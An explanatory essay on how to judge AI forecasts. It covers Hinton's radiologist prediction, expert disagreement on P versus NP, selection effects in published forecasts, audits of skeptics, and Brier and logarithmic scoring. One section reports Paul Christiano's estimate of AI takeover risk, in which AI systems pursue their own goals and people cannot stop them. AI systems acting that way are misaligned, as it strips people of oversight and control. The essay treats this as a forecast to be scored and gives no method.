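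According to Gans in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton, and neither objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time because deep learning had just proved successful at diagnosing images. We can't tell how much of the silence was due to the argument and how much to Hinton himself. Hinton says that when he said the same thing at a hospital, "it did not go down too well". The doctors had their careers to defend, but they also knew what a radiologist's daily work involved.

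The five-year deadline passed in 2021 and the ten-year one in November 2026. Gans, writing almost ten years after the forecast, reported that "radiologists are thriving". Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous archive of failed predictions, records that by the mid-2020s the number of American radiologists had grown, the profession was still short of staff, and radiologists used AI as an aid. Neither source gives an official count.

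Hinton's advice depended on many more assumptions than his forecast did. AI could become better at reading scans without making radiologists unnecessary, because some of them also perform image-guided procedures, which are harder to automate. Training also takes so long that mistakes are slow to correct. A doctor who was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke was still only in the second year of residency when The New Republic published the doctor's article in October 2024. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, the shortage would have become worse.

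Hinton has since corrected himself in two ways. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong on timing but not direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together, with AI making the radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" (quoted in The Decoder). Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarizes another conversation, in which he said he had underestimated the time by a factor of about three. That would move the date by which AI largely replaces radiologists from 2021 to about 2031. But if radiologists and AI keep working together, the forecast was wrong about what would happen to the profession as well as the date.

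### Did backing neural networks show skill?

Hinton's admirers can reply that his reputation rests on more than a lucky guess. Around the time he began his doctorate in Edinburgh, his supervisor gave up on neural networks and moved to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Hinton recalls on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he spent five years as that supervisor's student, and he stuck with neural networks for nearly four decades before AlexNet.

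Denrell and colleagues give this reply some support. In their model, an early success brings money and contacts that help even unskilled people succeed again, so a second success is only weak evidence of skill. With their numbers, someone who succeeds twice has a 64% chance of being skilled. Success after an early failure can be stronger evidence. If half of skilled people but only 5% of unskilled people succeed after failing, someone who does so has an 87% chance of being skilled. Data on Canadian ice hockey players fit this idea. Among players who reached the National Hockey League, those whom the junior league had initially passed over scored more points and earned more than those it had selected.

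Hinton's success after long neglect is therefore good evidence of skill at research. But a researcher may sensibly spend a career on an idea with a 10% chance of working if the reward is large and few others are trying it, so succeeding does not show that the researcher judged the odds well. Decades spent on one idea also amount to only one bet, and few people hear about those who were just as stubborn about ideas that failed. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) explains that someone who looks only at successes may find a trait that many winners share without learning whether it is equally common among losers.

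Forecasting skill would show up in a record of several forecasts. Suppose a forecaster lists ten unrelated events that colleagues consider 5% likely, and gives each a 50% chance. The chance that three or more of them happen is about 1% if the colleagues are right and about 95% if the forecaster is right. Ten forecasts could therefore be enough to show skill, provided that the forecaster publishes the whole list in advance and somebody counts the misses.

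Even then, about 12 out of 1,000 forecasters with no special insight would get three or more forecasts right by luck. We should therefore wait for the next ten forecasts from anyone picked out this way before trusting their record. Before trusting a forecast about radiologists, we would also want a record of forecasts about how workplaces adopt AI, not only about what neural networks can learn.

### Two experts on P versus NP

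After the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Scott Aaronson felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Lance Fortnow still expects that it won't come in his lifetime. Both are leading complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are for computers, and both are well known for explaining the P versus NP problem, so readers can't use reputation to decide which forecast is right.

Aaronson's feeling followed another result, OpenAI's proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes roughly n^(9/4) steps. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that ω was 2, and had doubted it only because he saw no strong argument either way. He was more shocked that AI could prove any lower bound above 2, since he had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. If he was right about the difficulty,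 a proof of P ≠ NP may be close. But the result may show that he had overestimated how hard the bound was.

Fortnow's doubts are more technical. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he argues that the proofs supply no technique for handling the full power of computation, because calculations that only add and multiply, like those in VP ≠ VNP, could be much weaker than ordinary programs. A fast randomized method can tell whether such a calculation always gives zero, but the corresponding question is as hard as any problem in NP even for very simple logic circuits. Fortnow later compared pointing language models at P versus NP to getting cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A reader of Computational Complexity replied that mathematicians had eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, although the proof had to rule out every possible arrangement.

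Fortnow's and Aaronson's earlier statements about AI are more useful than their fame for judging their forecasts. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his proofs and checking it. In November 2026 he admitted on the blog Computational Complexity that he had "failed to imagine" that AI would be finding the proofs itself in less than five years. Aaronson did better, mostly because he avoided certainty. The night before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis became public, someone at dinner asked him whether a proof was still several years away, and he replied that one could no longer be sure of such things.

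Aaronson has also estimated the probability that P ≠ NP. He lowered it from 97% to 95% when AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. But about when a proof would come, he wrote, "Who the hell knows?" A day later he felt that it was "not far", departing from the habit that had served him well. Fortnow's record is a reason to discount his certainty about what AI won't do, though his technical argument has to be judged on its merits.

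### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent a standard way of training AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people who want to stop them are as powerless as an ordinary citizen against the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

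A week later he gave shorter-term numbers in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Unless development slowed, he also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year. These figures are consistent with one another, since a 50% risk over three years comes to about 21% a year if spread evenly, and Christiano expected much of it to come later. This shows that he had thought about the numbers, but not that they are accurate.

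Christiano cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His standing also persuaded people. Häggström (2026), who already expected transformative AI sooner than he once had, wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the interview strengthened that expectation. He said Christiano's words "carry considerable weight" because Christiano is among the world's most respected and qualified AI safety researchers. It is reasonable to listen to someone who has worked on a problem for years, especially when he asks AI companies, including the one he helps oversee, to stop improving their training methods for now. But ten commentators who change their forecasts after hearing the same interview add no independent evidence.

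Nobody can score the warning yet, and a year without a takeover would favour a 1% risk estimate over a 10% estimate by only 1.1 to 1. The superintelligence forecast is easier to test. If development doesn't slow and no superintelligence exists by November 2027, the evidence will favour someone who thought it nearly impossible over Christiano by about 1.5 to 1. His coin-flip forecast applied only to development at full speed, so it won't count if developers slow down.

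## Which forecasts reach the public

The forecasts that reach the public are those that somebody chose to make publicly, a journalist chose to print and later writers chose to repeat, so few people see what a typical AI researcher expects. Marvin Minsky is still credited with one of the most famous forecasts in the history of AI, although he said he never made it.

### Minsky in *Life* magazine

In 1970 the magazine *Life* published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach's article about a robot at Stanford. Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this a little optimistic and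 often estimated 15 years, but all agreed that such a machine would be built.

Muehlhauser collected reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky vehemently denied it when he saw it in print, and in an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team was switching computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Darrach also claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. He misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

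Minsky's denial is somewhat credible because he made it immediately, eight years before the deadline, when the forecast had not yet failed. His later account of what he had believed is harder to trust. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. Minsky's 1967 forecast shows that he was an optimist, but Darrach may well have invented the eight-year deadline.

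Darrach's account of the other researchers also looks doubtful. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, only about 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years. Darrach had either talked mostly to optimists or remembered their answers better than the others.

People still repeat the quotation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), the catalogue run by Boys Who Cried AI, lists it as a failed forecast with a 1978 deadline and doesn't mention the denial. More cautious statements from the period are much less famous. In a widely read 1960 paper, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported an estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. He inferred that people and computers would think in partnership for about 15 years, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", a range that is hard to turn into a headline.

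### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Researchers can avoid selective quotation by collecting every forecast they can find. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance, if stated. If someone had predicted only partial AI, or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, so the dates don't all refer to the same thing.

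Forecast dates for human-level AI often differed by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts, and found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that the two groups' predictions were indistinguishable, which suggested that expertise helped very little in making them.

Four years later, Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet column. The public data recorded how people had arrived at their dates but not who was an expert. In these data, 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who gave an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert. Darrach, the *Life* journalist,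 was counted as an expert, and I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups.

Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
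| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts now differ. AGI researchers chose a date 10 to 25 years away twice as often as other AI researchers did, and people outside all three groups were the most pessimistic. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages matter less than the order. We also can't tell from the data which group was right.

Several of the original findings do not depend on the misread column. The forecasters disagreed by decades, so many of them must be badly wrong. They also favored dates about 20 years away, though this is only weak evidence of a habit. A popular explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for anyone to check the forecast during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, the Maes–Garreau law, which says that people expect AI to arrive just in time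 to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They also found that the new predictions resembled 15 old ones that had already failed. This is weaker evidence against the new predictions than it seems, because the failed ones had to be relatively short-term. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2050 could not be among the 15, however bad it was.

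### Who chooses to speak

People who make public forecasts are also likely to be more optimistic than those who say nothing. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that the median predicted date in voluntary public statements is less than a decade earlier than in surveys. The estimated gap is larger, around two decades, when the forecasters come from a group selected for optimism, such as people who chose to work on AGI. Both figures are rough judgements.

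Published forecasts can differ from what researchers believe even if everyone is honest. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 30 expect HLMI in 30 years, 40 expect it in 40 years and 30 expect it in 80 years. The median is 40 years. Someone who expects a revolution within a working lifetime has more reason to write about it than someone who expects nothing for 80 years. If half of the first group publish a forecast, a fifth of the second and a tenth of the third, readers will see 15 forecasts of 30 years, 8 of 40 years and 3 of 80 years. The median published forecast is then 30 years, ten years shorter than the median for all 100 researchers.

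The vast majority of early AI publications contained no forecast of when human-level machines would arrive. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who doubted that progress would be rapid may have had less reason to raise the subject.

The people who compile forecasts make a further selection. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 individual forecasts that contractors had originally gathered for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together, these three sources supplied about 70% of the collection. MIRI had created LessWrong, the website that published most of the interviews, and one of the futurists had co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser points out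 that searchers with different friends, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

Even answers to the same question may not be comparable, because people can interpret or replace the question in ways that a graph of their dates doesn't show. Kruel asked when machines would be roughly as good as humans at various kinds of work. According to AI Impacts, one interviewee took this to mean machines that process information on the same principles as people. Another, Nils Nilsson, preferred to say when AI could do about 80% of human jobs.

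Selection of this kind makes public statements a poor guide to what experts believe, but the experts may be wrong too, and an early date isn't necessarily a bad forecast. In recent years, AI researchers answering confidential surveys have expected some milestones much too late, while the company leaders making the loudest public promises have been only slightly too optimistic. Adjusting the leaders' dates to match the surveys would have made them less accurate.

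### Lists of failed predictions

When a bold forecast fails, it may go into a list of failures, which people then use as evidence that AI forecasters are overconfident. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions classifies forecasts as "closed (falsified)" or "open". It has no category for forecasts that came true, so its settled forecasts have a failure rate of 100% by design.

Suppose one person makes 100 forecasts at 90% confidence and 92 come true, while another makes eight at 90% and none come true. An archive of failed forecasts would list eight for each person and leave out the first person's 92 successes, so readers couldn't tell from it that the first is well calibrated and the second is badly overconfident.

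The archive has 17 closed entries for forecasts made between 1958 and 2017, and all of these forecasts predicted too much progress. A reader who knew only these cases would not learn that forecasters can also predict too little.

Some of the archive's entries are hard to call failed forecasts. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg described human-level perception and general cognition as "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years. Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second "either now or in the near future"; the archive added the 2021 deadline. In 1965 Good considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century. If he meant 55%, he gave a 45% chance that no one would, so this one miss is almost no evidence about his calibration.

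AI Forecast Ledger is fairer because it also records successes, but it selects "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026, one of its five settled forecasts had come true. Whether that shows overconfidence depends on the forecasters' probabilities, which the scorecard doesn't give. If each forecaster meant 20%, one success in five is the expected result. If the forecasts were independent and the probabilities were right, one success or none would happen about 19% of the time at 50% each, and about once in 2,000 times at 90% each. Phrases like "completely obvious" suggest that some of the forecasters were very sure, but readers have to guess what probabilities they had in mind.

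People who record forecasts also have to decide, often years later, what each forecast meant. Geoffrey Hinton forecast that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger counts this as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. By that rule he was plainly wrong, because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. But the size of the profession doesn't measure whether deep learning does better than radiologists.

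Collecting forecasts regardless of fame solves part of the problem. For *What Hacker News said would happen, and what actually did* (2026), HN Predictions extracted 14,035 checkable forecasts from 670 threads on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. It graded the 5,807 that had come due, of which 41% came true cleanly. Many of the forecasts have nothing to do with AI. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, lists forecasts in each edition and later grades them itself. It counts 31 of its 59 forecasts from 2018 to 2024 as correct, eight as partly correct and 20 as wrong. Because the forecasts are published in advance, the failed ones can't be dropped unnoticed.

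Success rates alone can't measure overconfidence, even in these better samples. The State of AI Report notes that a forecaster could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, and it prefers to predict unlikely events. A 53% success rate is excellent for events that most people considered 10% likely, but poor for forecasts made with 90% confidence.

### Sceptics by the same standard

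Writers who doubt AI also repeat the most striking version of a claim. In 2025 the AI critic Gary Marcus, citing an MIT study, wrote in the *New York Times* that 95% of companies that tried AI pilot projects found little or no return. The newsletter Understanding AI checked the study and found that the 95% referred to custom-built business tools. Of the pilots that used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, 40% led to successful implementation. A 60% failure rate is still high, but it is less memorable than 95% and suggests a different forecast.

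A claim about what AI can't do may also be true when it is published and false by the time others repeat it. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a study by Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford, who tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had stopped being true or become much weaker. Someone who read in 2024 that language models can't count the letters in "strawberry" and never checked again would be too pessimistic, even though the claim was true when they read it.

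Ed Zitron is probably the best-known AI sceptic whose forecasts someone has checked at length. He runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a *WIRED* profile that calls him "a go-to source for AI naysaying". The introduction to *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), a podcast debate about the AI boom from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called his work on AI finances "must-reads, even for his critics".

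In 2026 the blogger Dan Luu compared Ed Zitron's forecasts with what had happened since, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* The post goes through one argument in detail, then lists the rest. Luu chose Zitron because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. Luu doesn't work for an AI company and has no unusual stake in one, but admits to a bias against people who say something is impossible when it is already happening.

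In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year earlier. Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew by 15% or more in 2025. Zitron's evidence about Meta was an apparent fall in Facebook's users, which Luu traced to an outside company's unreliable estimates. Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline.

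Other forecasts were more specific. Zitron expected Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, to sell for a fire-sale price, and thought even $10 billion was implausible. It sold for $60 billion in 2026. He also said the AI bubble would pop "No later than Q2 2026", but Anthropic's record-breaking share sale that November suggests it had not burst by June. Luu found that most of Zitron's later forecasts either could not be proved wrong or had deadlines that had not yet passed.

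Luu also criticizes Zitron's descriptions of the present, which matter because forecasters who don't notice progress have no reason to change their forecasts. In January 2026 Zitron wrote that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* compares his articles from 2024 and 2026 and finds that in 2024 he repeatedly predicted that generative AI would not and could not get much better.

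This is good evidence that Zitron was overconfident, because "no later than" leaves very little room for doubt. It is weak evidence about sceptics in general, because Luu picked one man whom people cite often, and famous sceptics are no more representative of sceptics than famous enthusiasts are of enthusiasts.

Some of Zitron's broader worries may still prove right. In Where's Your Ed At's *AI Bubble 2027*, he passes on an investor's estimate that puts the real collapse around February 2027, which is still to come. A Hacker News reader quoted by Tsai agrees with him that AI companies are unlikely to earn enough to cover their commitments, and that building too many data centres could cause an economic crisis, but this case is more moderate than the one Zitron usually makes. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* argues that people often remember his writing as milder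 than it is, and that better-qualified critics deserve the attention he gets.

Recht (2026) argues in *The Reverent in the Right* that critics shouldn't be judged as forecasters, because diagnosing what is wrong with an industry is different from predicting an event. This is a fair defence of someone who argues that AI concentrates power in a few companies, but it doesn't cover the sale price and deadline that Zitron gave.

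Similar audits of enthusiasts have had mixed results. In 2022 Luu examined old predictions by futurists on Wikipedia's list, including Kurzweil, and found that both the predictions and the reasoning were generally wrong. Using Wikipedia's list prevented Luu from choosing the worst cases, but it still selected for fame. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) was more favourable, though a commenter thought that some of the grading was still too harsh. The graders marked as incorrect the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein's 1949 prediction of space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later. If graders can disagree about a prediction like this, comparing the verdicts of two different audits is a poor way to decide whether sceptics or enthusiasts forecast better.

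### Mistaking confidence for competence

Luu suspects that people cite Zitron because he seems to have looked at the numbers, and that few of them check whether the numbers support his argument. Tsai also quotes the view that Zitron's articles feel substantial because they often run to tens of thousands of words. Neither writer tested these explanations on readers, but they are plausible, because most people can't assess a company's accounts or a new training method and have to judge the speaker by things they can see, such as fluency, detail and confidence.

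Trusting confident people often works in everyday life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who know a subject sound confident 80% of the time and people who don't know it sound confident 20% of the time. If half of all speakers know the subject, a confident speaker has an 80% chance of knowing it. A plumber who sounds sure about a leak is usually worth believing, partly because customers will soon find out if the plumber is wrong.

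Publicity weakens this signal. If producers and reporters prefer confident guests, speakers learn to sound confident whether or not they know much. Suppose that 95% of knowledgeable guests and 90% of the others sound confident. A confident guest then has only a 51% chance of knowing the subject, but a listener who still relies on the everyday rule will think the chance is 80%.

Forecasters may also misjudge how reliable their own forecasts are. Armstrong and Sotala explain that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and that most people who forecast human-level AI get no such feedback. An expert can therefore sincerely claim 90% confidence without knowing whether it is justified.

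Armstrong and Sotala suggest that readers test a non-expert's forecast by imagining that it came from Warren Buffett, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If the forecast becomes more or less convincing, the reader has been judging the speaker instead of the argument.

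## How forecasts are scored

Scoring lets people judge a forecast without judging the person who made it. First, someone writes the resolution criteria, and then the forecaster states a probability or a range. Afterwards, a judge decides what happened, calculates a score and compares it with the score a simple rule would have received. Mistakes in the resolution criteria are the hardest to repair, because by the time anyone notices them, both sides know which interpretation would favour them.

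### Writing the question

When a benchmark's problems change over time, the criteria for scoring a forecast have to name the set of problems as well as the score and the date. LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, is one example. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the institute's panel expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, but scores on later sets may be lower. If the best model scored 33% on one set and 13% on the next, two people who disagreed about AI's progress could each cite the result that supported their view. Amodei's forecast about code was similarly unclear about whether to count only merged lines or all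 lines.

Some targets have no agreed measure. Nobody is likely to test AI in every non-physical occupation, for example, so the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI resolves when more than half of its panel agrees that AGI exists. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend this kind of substitute for topics that are hard to score objectively. Researchers can test how well forecasters predict one another's judgements.

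The substitute can confuse people. The institute's white paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030.

Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the more likely outcome, 20%. The same belief could therefore appear as 23%, 36% or 20%. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong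 question. The mistake is understandable, because the question ran to three and a half pages and the panel's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on a whole survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

The institute corrected its report but defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score. titotal suggested asking experts for both their own probability and a prediction of the panel's verdict. That seems right, since the first answer shows what the expert believes and the second can be scored.

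### Waiting for the deadline

A question about whether something will happen "by the end of 2030" can resolve as yes on any day, but it can usually resolve as no only at the deadline. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 50% to each of 100 such events, and 20 of them have happened by the end of 2026. If we score only the questions settled by then, every scored event happened, so the 50% forecasts look far too low. This is another selection effect, and it makes forecasters of AI seem to have expected too little progress. Scoring each question only after its deadline, even if the answer was known years earlier, corrects this.

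### The Brier score

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade a forecast such as "a 70% chance of rain" when Brier (1950) addressed the problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Some researchers, like Brier, add up the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles the score on yes-or-no questions.

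A hypothetical forecaster answers ten questions about whether AI will reach a given score on a given benchmark by 31 December. The forecaster gives five events a 90% chance and the other five a 20% chance. Four of the events given 90% happen, and so do two of those given 20%.

| Forecast and outcome | Number of questions | Squared error for each | Logarithmic penalty for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, happened | 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
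| 90%, didn't happen | 1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 20%, happened | 2 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 20%, didn't happen | 3 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Average over all ten | 10 | 0.225 | 0.66 |

We can split the Brier score of 0.225 into three parts to see where it comes from. If we group the questions by the probability the forecaster gave, then:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here N is the number of questions, nₖ is the number in group k, pₖ is the probability stated for that group, oₖ is the share of the group's events that happened, and ō is the share of all events that happened.

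The first part measures errors in calibration. The forecaster said 90% for half the questions, where 80% was right, and 20% for the other half, where 40% was right, which gives 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.025. The second part, called resolution (unrelated to resolution criteria), measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. The two groups' rates, 80% and 40%, are each 20 points from the overall rate of 60%, so this part is 0.04. It is subtracted because it counts in the forecaster's favour. The last part, uncertainty, depends only on the questions and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225.

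A perfectly calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell which events will happen. Someone who knew only that six of the ten events would happen, and gave each a 60% chance, would have no calibration error but also no resolution, and would score 0.24. The forecaster in our example did slightly better despite being overconfident in both directions.

A score of 0.225 means little without a baseline. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so our forecaster did only slightly better than a coin flip. For AI, trend extrapolation is a harder baseline to beat. If anyone could have scored 0.20 by extending last year's trends, the forecaster added nothing. Scores on different sets of questions also aren't comparable. If 95% of the events on a list happen, saying 95% every time scores 0.0475 without any idea which ones won't.

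Luck also affects scores. If our forecaster's probabilities had all been exactly right, the expected score would have been 0.125, but there would still have been a 15% chance of a score of 0.225 or worse. Adding questions reduces the effect of luck only slowly. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test that compared an AI forecaster with prediction markets on 64 questions, which the AI forecaster's developers said were too few to show which was more accurate.

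### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the penalty is:

penalty = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Our forecaster's average penalty is 0.66, compared with 0.69 for saying 50% every time, so the forecaster did slightly better than that baseline on both scores.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score treat extreme confidence differently. If the forecaster had said 99% instead of 90% for the first five events, the Brier score would have risen only to 0.238, still better than always saying 50%. The logarithmic score would have risen to 0.85, much worse than always saying 50%, because the penalty for the one failure would have been 4.6. If the forecaster had said 100%, the Brier score would have been 0.24, but the logarithmic score would have been infinite, and no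 later success could have made up for it. Anyone who says that AI will "never" do something, and means it literally, is taking the same risk.

The forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The logarithmic score suits questions where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, such as the risk of a catastrophe. The Brier score penalizes a single rash answer less, which is an advantage if the answer may have been a typing error.

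### Why honesty is the best policy

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, suppose someone believes that an event has probability p but says q. The expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p but reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster can't change. The second is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%.

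Scoring rules that seem as reasonable as squared error can reward exaggeration. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Forecasters in a tournament that used this score would learn to claim certainty about anything they thought more likely than not.

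A proper score removes the incentive to exaggerate only for people who care only about their expected score. The squared term (q − p)² is the same penalty for exaggeration as in the model of the speaker who wants investment. Scoring that speaker's forecasts therefore increases the penalty without removing the benefit of exaggerating. A prize for the single best score also gives contestants a reason to exaggerate, because they then care about their rank.

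### Ranges

Many forecasts about AI concern a date or a number, and for these forecasters can give a range instead of a probability. If someone gives many 80% ranges, about 80% of them should contain the right answer. Suppose our forecaster also gave an 80% range for the score on each of the ten benchmarks, and six of the ranges contained the actual score. That is below the expected eight, but a well-calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer about 12% of the time.

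Coverage is easy to manipulate. A forecaster asked for 80% ranges on ten benchmarks could say "between 0% and 100%" for eight, give absurd ranges for the other two, and have perfect coverage. A better measure adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing the result, and lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the result to the nearest end of the range. If a model gets 72%, a forecast of 40% to 60% scores 20 + 10 × 12 = 140, while a forecast of 30% to 80% scores 50. If the model had gotten 55%, the narrower range would have been better, at 20 against 50.

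Recording whether each miss was above or below the range is also useful, because coverage alone treats both the same. Results that are repeatedly above the range mean that the forecaster expected too little progress, and results that are repeatedly below it mean that the forecaster expected too much.

### Why many AI forecasts count as a few

The chances of bad luck given above assume independent questions, but AI forecasts tend to succeed or fail together. When every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the average of n errors is only as informative as this many independent ones:

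n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between questions is 0.3, ten questions provide as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, and 100 provide as much as 3.3. Adding more questions cannot raise this number above 1/r, or about 3.3. A scorer who wants more evidence needs questions from different years or on different subjects, such as hospital staffing as well as mathematics.

A run of successes needs the same discount, since an enthusiast's bold forecasts that all came true in one year may have depended on a single correct guess.

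### Testing for overreaction

All the scores so far need outcomes, but the way people change their forecasts can also provide some evidence of bias. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that AI will pass a certain test by the end of the year. They raise the forecast to 60% after a breakthrough, lower it to 30% when follow-up results disappoint, and lower it to 0% when the deadline passes and no AI has passed the test. We might suspect that the forecaster overreacted to the breakthrough.

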